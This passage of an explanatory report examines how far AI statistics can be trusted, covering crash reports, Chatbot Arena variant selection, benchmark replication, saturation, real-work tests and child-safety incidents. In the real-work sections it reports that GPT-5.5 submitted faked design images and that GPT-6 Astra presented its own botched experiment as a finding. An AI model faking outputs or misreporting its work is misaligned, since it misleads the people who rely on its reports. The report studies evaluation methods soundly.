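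They apply this to a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about it in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025, which would mean roughly 850,000 and 1.24 million victims. Multiplying both years' counts by 20 gives a better idea of the scale but does not change the trend. The surveys are older than the AI tools in question, and nobody knows how many of the complaints involved AI.

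Comparing compulsory with voluntary reporting can also show how many incidents go unreported. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives an example from hospitals in New York State. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state, about one for every 63 in the compulsory system. The voluntary system covers only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, which probably explains some of the gap.

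Dixon and Frase also credit the compulsory reports with a safety improvement. After the state introduced new procedures in 2001, operations on the wrong patient or body part fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. The number of operations in a state changes little from year to year, so here a count is a reasonable substitute for a rate. But with numbers this small, the fall could easily be chance.

### Compulsory crash reports

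The US government's list of crashes involving automated vehicles is the closest thing to a full record of AI harm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report these crashes since 2021. Dixon and Frase note that between 2016 and 2021, the agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. From July 2021 to May 2023, it recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation. The first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, but most of the increase surely came from the new rule, since nothing suggests that the cars became that much more dangerous.

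Even when reporting is compulsory, crash counts may not be comparable. According to NHTSA, a company must report a driverless car's crash if it caused certain kinds of injury or property damage. For driver assistance, where a human has to stay alert, the crash must be more serious, such as one that sets off an airbag. Comparing the two totals would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Traffic Technology Today also reported that some vehicles transmit crash data automatically, while companies learn of other crashes through customers' complaints. A manufacturer with better-connected cars may seem to have more crashes because it hears about more of them.

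Mengesha and colleagues use these reports for their most confident result. Reported driverless crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the researchers estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. By that estimate, the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and they give "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

However, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash in June 2025, halfway through the second year, and the calculation does not adjust for this. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, so the new rule would explain the whole fall only if it had eliminated about 740 reports. It may well have eliminated some, because most of the earlier reports concerned very minor crashes.

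The evidence for that comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed everything that would make a comparison with human drivers unfair.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Records that companies submitted | 1,692 |
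| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes serious enough that a driver might have told the police | 159 |
| Those involving a Waymo car with no human driver | 64 |

Many records were duplicates, often because two companies had to report the same crash. According to a 2026 NHTSA notice, the revised order largely ends this double reporting, which will reduce the number of records even if the number of crashes stays the same.

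Teoh and colleagues made their largest cut by reading the description of each crash and excluding those they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. They did this because human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, while companies had to report even scrapes. Such judgements are subjective, but they agree fairly well with other evidence, since the records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the team considered reportable and 16% of those it did not.

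### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Its cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. The 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

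Waymo has published its own analysis of a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the analysis draws on compulsory federal reports and lists the ones it used, so other researchers can check it.

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes could have tilted the comparison. Because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo divided the human rate by 0.68, which raised it by nearly half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injury or death, and found 95% fewer of them.

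The independent study also supports the injury figure. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Both rates are less than half of those in Waymo's analysis because the two studies count different crashes, but the reduction is almost the same, at 81%. A bias that affects both rates equally cancels out in this comparison. Another bias remains, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty and there were fewer people to injure. This helps explain why Waymo's advantage is larger for injuries than for crashes in general.

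Waymo's record also shows how misleading a count can be. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars have had about 180 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. That total will keep rising as long as the company expands, even if its cars continue to improve. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance.

Crash rates can't be calculated for most of Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the distance their cars drive. Cruise, which stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same police-report standard, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage to divide them by. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how common crashes are among the other companies' vehicles.

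## Whether published benchmark scores are selected to flatter

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which benchmark scores to publish, and a good score brings them attention and customers. Critics therefore suspect that published scores make models look better than they are. This suspicion combines three questions that need different evidence:

- Is a published score accurate, meaning that anyone else who ran the same test would get about the same result?
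- Which scores did the developer publish, and which did it leave out?
- Did the developer tune the model to do well on this particular test?

A student who sits an exam five times and shows employers only the best certificate is presenting a genuine but selected result. If the student practised on old papers from the same exam, the certificate is still genuine, but it may poorly reflect what the student knows about the rest of the subject.

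### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023. It later took the name LMArena and now goes by Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models without knowing which they are, and votes for the better one. These contests, called battles, feed into the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating strength from wins and losses. If model i has strength πᵢ and model j has strength πⱼ, then:

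chance that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win three votes out of four. Arena converts the strengths into scores that work like chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of ten points means winning about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested several variants of a model under anonymous names, seen the scores, and then put only one on the public ranking. The study drew on records of about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. To count the variants, the team collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including models' replies about their identity. Meta had 27 private variants, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and university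 laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. According to the conference version of the paper, Meta then made one of the 27 public, and it entered the ranking in second place.

Companies may have been testing several private variants at once as early as November 2024. That month, a Google model reached the top of the ranking on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took the lead back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly take the lead twice in a week without testing several variants at once. That is a reasonable guess, but their count of private variants starts later.

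Several of the team work for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models was appearing in few battles, and they disclose this in the paper.

### How much luck adds to the best of 27

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so by chance it comes out a little too high or too low. The two errors are equally likely if a developer tests one variant, but a developer that tests many and keeps the highest score will tend to pick a variant whose score came out too high.

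Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and their scores vary around the true value in a bell curve. The typical size of this chance error is called the standard error. Each score has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard errors too high. The chance that all 27 stay below that level is 0.977^27, or just over half, so the best score will be more than two standard errors too high almost half the time. On average, it will be about two standard errors too high.

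| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The excess grows slowly after the first few variants, so a limit of ten would remove less of it than one might expect. Collecting more votes reduces the excess by shrinking the standard error, and four times as many votes would halve that error.

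Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of choosing the best of several variants whose average score was 1,200. Their paper's summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points with ten variants, but the main text reports a gain of about 50 points with 20. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, a 100-point gain would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a 50-point gain would require about 27. The standard deviation for real variants isn't known outside the companies that make them. In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by choosing the best of several variants, while the rival submitted only one.

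The team also ran a test on the real site. In March 2025 it submitted the same small model twice under different names, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could produce a gap of 17. This supports the argument, since a developer could have kept the 1,069 and discarded the 1,052. But two copies are too few to measure how much a developer gains from submitting 27.

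Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. The margins of error for the two scores overlap only slightly, so visitors probably preferred one version to the other.

### The leaderboard's reply

LMArena disputed most of the study's claims. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that it had published its policy on unreleased models since March 2024 and had always given public scores only to models that the public can use. By this account, nobody retracts a score, because an unreleased variant never had a public one. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, counting image models. However, it promised that a future version of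 the policy would explicitly allow several variants, which suggests that the existing version was unclear about this.

LMArena's main objection was to the simulation by Singh and colleagues. Its short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separated two reasons why the best of many variants scores highly. One variant may really be better, in which case its higher score is correct, and helping developers find it is part of a benchmark's job. Or the variant may have been lucky, and only that luck counts as bias. The simulation mixed the two, and the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed.

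In LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Since the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, this implies a standard error of about five points. With 27 variants, luck would add about ten points.

Both sides are therefore partly right. Picking the best score inflates it, but by much less than 100 points if luck is the only cause. An extra ten points cannot lift a mediocre model to second place, but it can move a model past a few close rivals, since four models scored within the 17-point gap between the identical copies.

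A comparison between developers can be unfair even when the differences between variants are real. If one company picks the variant that Arena's visitors like best out of 27, and another picks its only entry without using visitors' votes, the first company will probably rank higher even if its models are no better overall.

### Whether the public score uses fresh votes

LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new visitors vote. Votes cast after a developer has chosen its variant are indeed unaffected by the luck that led to the choice. But LMArena acknowledged that it used to announce a model's score once the model had collected 2,000 votes since testing began, so the lucky votes that had helped a variant win also counted towards its public score at launch.

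Later votes reduce the effect of luck but do not remove it. If the standard error is five points with 3,000 votes, it is about six with 2,000, and the best of 27 equally good variants would start about 12 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would cut the excess to about six points. Cutting it to about one point would take 18,000 new votes, and most of the launch publicity would be over by then.

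The organisers have since changed the rules several times. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after its release, but only if the developer had more than ten models in private testing at once. Meta, with 27, would have met this condition, but a developer with ten would not. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label replaced this one for every model first tested anonymously. The new label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", with no fixed number.

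The same rule appears in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) and in a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. The policy does not require Arena to publish the scores of variants that are never released, or to drop the earlier votes once a score is no longer preliminary. Arena can drop earlier votes, and did so in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*).

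Arena's policy is stricter for public models. Once Arena starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and the score is published whatever it is. Singh and colleagues wanted the same rule for private variants, and a limit of perhaps three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. If readers knew how many variants a developer had tested, they could estimate how much choosing the best one had raised the published score and subtract that amount.

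Arena did accept a recommendation about retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that hardly appeared in battles any more, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Retirement matters because visitors' questions change. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a model that left before the change keeps a score based on the older mix. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which makes the problem visible but does not correct the old scores. It also reweights battles so that models that appear often do not dominate the calculation.

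### Tuning a model to Arena's voters

Meta's Llama 4 entry raised the question of tuning as well as selection. The model on the ranking was an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then arranged to add the version that people could download. Until then, the public score was for a different model from the one most users would get, despite the rule about public availability.

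Developers can also learn from the questions that visitors put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. Developers that test more private variants get more data. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. Old questions are useful because some are asked again, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

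To see how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena. Another AI model compared their answers with those of a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge.

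| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human voters, so the experiment does not prove that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on ArenaHard have a 98.6% correlation with those on Arena. That correlation might weaken for models trained specifically on such questions, so the objection has some merit. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data can raise a score without making a model more knowledgeable, but it is not evidence that any particular company did this.

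LMArena defends tuning models to visitors' preferences. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it wrote that if private testing helps models suit millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This argument is reasonable if the score only measures which answers people like, but it is less convincing when journalists and investors treat the top-ranked model as the most capable.

### How rarely anyone checks a score

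Arena is only one ranking. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, taken from 30 organisations that included developers and independent testers. The results cover 49,865 different pairs of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of these pairs had a score from only one party.

The only party reporting a result is often not the developer. About 15% of results on agent benchmarks came only from the developer, as did less than 1% on safety benchmarks. The 98.2% figure therefore measures how often readers lack a second report of the same test, not how often they have to take a company's word. The collection also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models, and it may miss some second reports.

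Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same measure. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%, a threshold the team chose. Among all pairs of model and benchmark reported by several organisations, only 7.2% showed such a gap, probably because many of those reports had no measure in common. The 181 cases may also be unrepresentative, since they make up less than half a percent of the material and testers may be more likely to repeat a test when the first result looks odd.

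Scores can disagree without anyone having exaggerated, because organisations may word their prompts differently, allow different numbers of attempts, or choose different settings for how random a model's answers are. The threshold is also the same for every benchmark, however few questions it has. On a 50-question test, three answers changing between runs can move the score by six points. The warning appears whichever score is higher, so the 51.9% includes any cases in which a developer's figure was lower.

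Readers could judge these explanations better if they knew how each test was run, but 96.5% of the results were reported without at least one basic setting. For the 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat the test and the developers' contained 0.0%. The audit is therefore strong evidence that outsiders cannot properly check most scores, but weak evidence that the scores are too high.

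### Repeating developers' tests

Running the benchmark again is a more direct check on accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It compared the reported score with its own result for one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
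| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two scores really agreed, was above 0.3 for every model. Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that developers had used majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

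This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark. Small ones would be harder to detect. Epoch's scores had standard errors of two to three points, so a developer's figure would have had to be roughly four to six points off before the test flagged it. Those errors probably include chance variation in which questions are on the benchmark. Since Epoch and the developers used the same questions, chance may explain less of the difference between their scores than the test allowed.

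Developers reported seven of the scores. Six were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If developers' scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a small bias, or of developers knowing how to get the best results from their own models.

For the eighth score, Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed, because the company had not published a GPQA result for its model. The score is the lowest of the eight, but the model was also the oldest, so the low score may have had nothing to do with the omission. Checking the accuracy of published scores cannot detect results that were left out.

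### Benchmarks that developers report and ones they do not

If developers favour benchmarks that flatter their models, the models should seem more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical model that puts different benchmarks on one scale. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Its formula is:

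score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the capability of the AI model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model with a capability of 2.0 should score σ(1), or about 73%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and an α of 2. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. On this scale the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

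To check whether published scores are selected to flatter, the team split benchmarks created in 2024 or later into two groups: nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score, and ten on which none of them had. The team then estimated every model's capability from each group separately. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average. For the imaginary model above, that would raise the score from 73% to about 78%.

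The paper describes 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is a little over a fifth, or about two and a half months. A sixth would fit the faster pace of 0.69 units a year that the team found for the period starting in spring 2024.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups to see how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, and averaged 0.22. The 0.12-unit gap is therefore quite compatible with chance, and the team reports no significant evidence of tuning or strategic reporting.

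There may still have been an advantage. With only 19 benchmarks, random groups differ a good deal from each other. If those differences follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap had to be at least about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or around five months of progress, to be significant. The test could easily have missed an advantage of three months.

The grouping was also crude, because a benchmark counted as reported if even one of the eight developers had published a single score on it. Suppose one company publishes its coding results and omits its image results, while a rival does the opposite. Both benchmarks fall into the reported group, where each company's weak result offsets its strong one. The test would detect tuning that raised most models' scores on popular benchmarks, but it could easily miss companies that each leave out different results.

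Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself and took other results from outside sources, so many of the scores in the data did not come from developers' announcements. A company cannot make its model look better in Epoch's own runs by leaving a bad result out of a press release. The comparison is therefore better evidence about tuning than about selective reporting.

Where the data had several results for one model under different settings, the team kept the highest, which is a mild form of picking the best of several variants. This would matter here only if reported benchmarks had more such duplicates than the others.

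### Accurate scores in a selected set

These findings are compatible, because a published set can be misleading even if every score in it is correct. Ho and colleagues report that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability would predict and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If Anthropic published only coding scores and Google only image scores, each company's models would seem stronger than they are, even though anyone who repeated the published tests would confirm the results.

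Epoch's check and the critics' case therefore mostly concern different things. Epoch found that the published GPQA scores were about right, but this doesn't show how developers chose what to publish. Llama 4 Maverick, which appears in both, passed the check because Meta's GPQA score was close enough to Epoch's, but the version on Chatbot Arena had been customised for voters. Similarly, an archaeologist can correctly measure every stone flake in a museum without learning how many wooden tools have rotted.

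Selection makes an individual score wrong only when the developer chooses among noisy results from the same test, as when a company keeps the luckiest of 27 similar variants. Testing the chosen variant again with fresh votes or questions fixes this. Choosing among different benchmarks leaves each score as accurate as before, so someone has to run the tests the developer left out rather than repeat the published ones.

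Independent testers already do some of this, but they tend to use the same popular benchmarks as the developers. When Ho and colleagues did their study, Epoch itself was running five of the benchmarks in the data, and leading developers had published scores on all five.

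## Whether benchmark scores match performance in real work

Even if developers published every score, an employer still wouldn't know how well a model with a given score would do the job. Critics of benchmarks think scores overstate how well models would perform, because real work is messier than a test. But some errors make models look worse than they are. Testers may set a model up badly or mark its right answers as wrong, and outsiders cannot test the strongest models until a company releases them.

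### Why easily marked tasks dominate benchmarks

A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but only someone who understands buildings can mark an architect's drawing. Expert marking has to be repeated for every new model. Comparing 20 models on 500 tasks produces 10,000 answers, which would take one person 2,500 hours to mark at 15 minutes each. Testers therefore mostly use tasks that a computer can mark, such as calculations with one right answer and code that either runs or fails. These tasks dominate published scores, much as stone dominates archaeological finds because it survives. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives the reliance on easily graded tasks as one reason why AI's economic effects seem to lag behind its test results.

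Using AI models as judges would be cheaper, but their scores can be far too high. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried it on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the results, the AI judges overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. Judging a project fairly required opening the files in the right software and examining them as a client would, which current agents do poorly. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its design, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file itself. The AI judges did rank the models in roughly the right order, so they may be adequate for comparing models, though they are poor at estimating how much work a model can do.

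### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A better model could not score above 100%, so testers have little reason to keep running ExploitBench on new models.

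Scores can stop rising well before 100%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. The test's makers later had the same models select every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, and OpenAI used an early version with slightly different questions, which may also have affected the result.

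Testers drop saturated benchmarks, so the leading models still fail part of most benchmarks in use. The average score on current benchmarks could therefore stay at 50% for years while the models improved greatly. To track progress, researchers have to link old benchmarks to new ones, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does by combining many benchmarks into one number.

Designers can also keep a benchmark useful for longer by making it harder. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test based on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. At the basic difficulty, the leading models struggled to win any games at first but won over 90% of them six months later. At the highest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

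### Choosing the tasks

Unlike archaeologists, who cannot control whether wood survives in the soil, a benchmark's designers decide which tasks to include. They can choose tasks that are expensive to mark if somebody will pay for it. They also decide whose work counts, which can change the result completely.

For its benchmark GDPval, OpenAI chose around 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the leading models were approaching parity with professionals. A month later, the first results from the Remote Labor Index showed that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a standard a paying client would accept.

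Both benchmarks use paid work, but the freelance projects are long and varied. The 240 projects include animation, architecture and audio production, and half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Each requires a finished product that works as a whole, so one serious mistake can make the whole project fail. In a February 2026 review of benchmarks that aim to measure economic value, Epoch AI concluded that progress on them should go along with usefulness, but that their tasks are "too self-contained to indicate full automation".

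Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that a benchmark for the most advanced models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, rather than represent the whole economy. Their 206 tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and exclude government and real estate by design. This is a sensible choice for tracking the most advanced models, but the scores are of little use for judging a model's performance in real estate work.

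### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that repeated developers' GPQA tests, has also tested models on its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that the researcher Anson Ho started with three tasks that people at Epoch had done, and that the AI agents failed all of them.

In October 2026 Epoch reported a larger test with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart describe the procedure:

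1. Each of six models received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get.
2. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.
3. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when a task needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment on other AI models with a length limit too short for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models'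 abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. On the task of analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

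| Model | Benchmark index | Average on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |

The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two rounds are comparable, both companies' models improved on the benchmarks in a month, but only Anthropic's improved at Epoch's work. This result depends on a small number of tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between two equally good models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point difference would then be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to thirty.

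The finding that no model met the standard on any task understates what AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models can do. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks always leaves a list made up mostly of unsolved ones. The benchmarks still in use are skewed in the same way, because testers tend to stop running the ones that models have solved.

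A model can also save time on a task it fails. Suppose a report takes an employee four hours, and a model's draft meets 65% of the requirements. If the employee needs an hour to check the draft and 1.4 hours to do the remaining 35%, the draft saves 1.6 hours. But Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements. If the rest takes three hours, the draft saves no time.

### What goes wrong when children use AI

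Safety benchmarks raise the same question, because a model that gives acceptable answers in a test may still harm someone in real use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examines this using 1,331 reported incidents involving children. It assigns each incident one primary cause, whichever was most directly involved in the harm.

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
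| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The team concludes that a model "can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm". One of its examples is a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A benchmark that scores replies one at a time could miss this danger, because each reply might be acceptable by itself. In another case, a weapons detector at an American high school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The team counts this as a model failure but notes that the error was ordinary. It led to the handcuffing because nobody had to check the alert before armed police responded.

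However, the team did not run a safety benchmark on any of these systems or look up their scores, so the study cannot show whether systems with better scores caused less harm. The small share of model failures might mean that safety testing works. If developers find and fix most faults in a model before releasing it, the remaining incidents will mostly have other causes, just as the returning planes that Wald studied had few holes in their engines.

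The figures also depend on whether the team attributed a failure to the model or to its surroundings. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The team blamed this mainly on the decision to put the chatbot in an app with so many young users, but a benchmark could easily include conversations with a user who claims to be 13.

Before resolving their disagreements, the two people who classified the incidents had an agreement score of 0.67 on the primary cause, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. By the usual convention, this is barely high enough for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were between similar causes within the same broad group, such as malicious and merely improper use, so the totals in the table are probably more reliable than 0.67 suggests. Even if a third of the 779 incidents in the largest group were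 really model failures, about two thirds of all the incidents would still have another cause. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that model tests miss many causes of reported harm to children, though such reports are more likely to cover sudden, visible events.

### Low scores caused by the test

A good model can fail because of the software that runs the test. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark's software cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off mid-reasoning and recorded an empty reply. When the team removed this rule and gave the model room to finish, its score rose by 85.9 points. No other model had this problem, but many had different ones. Once the team ran all the benchmarks with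 the same settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

Wrong answer keys can lower scores too. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. They checked 998 of these automatically and found that the official answer was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653. They checked only questions where they suspected errors, so this rate does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole. The confirmed errors make up about 0.5% of the 48,662 questions in the eight benchmarks, although there may be more among the questions nobody checked.

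A few errors in a benchmark's answer key matter little when a model scores 50%, but they can account for most of its apparent mistakes when it scores 98%. Chandra and colleagues found such errors in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49, but several of its answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes. If four right answers had stayed marked as wrong, the published score would have been 90% instead of 98%.

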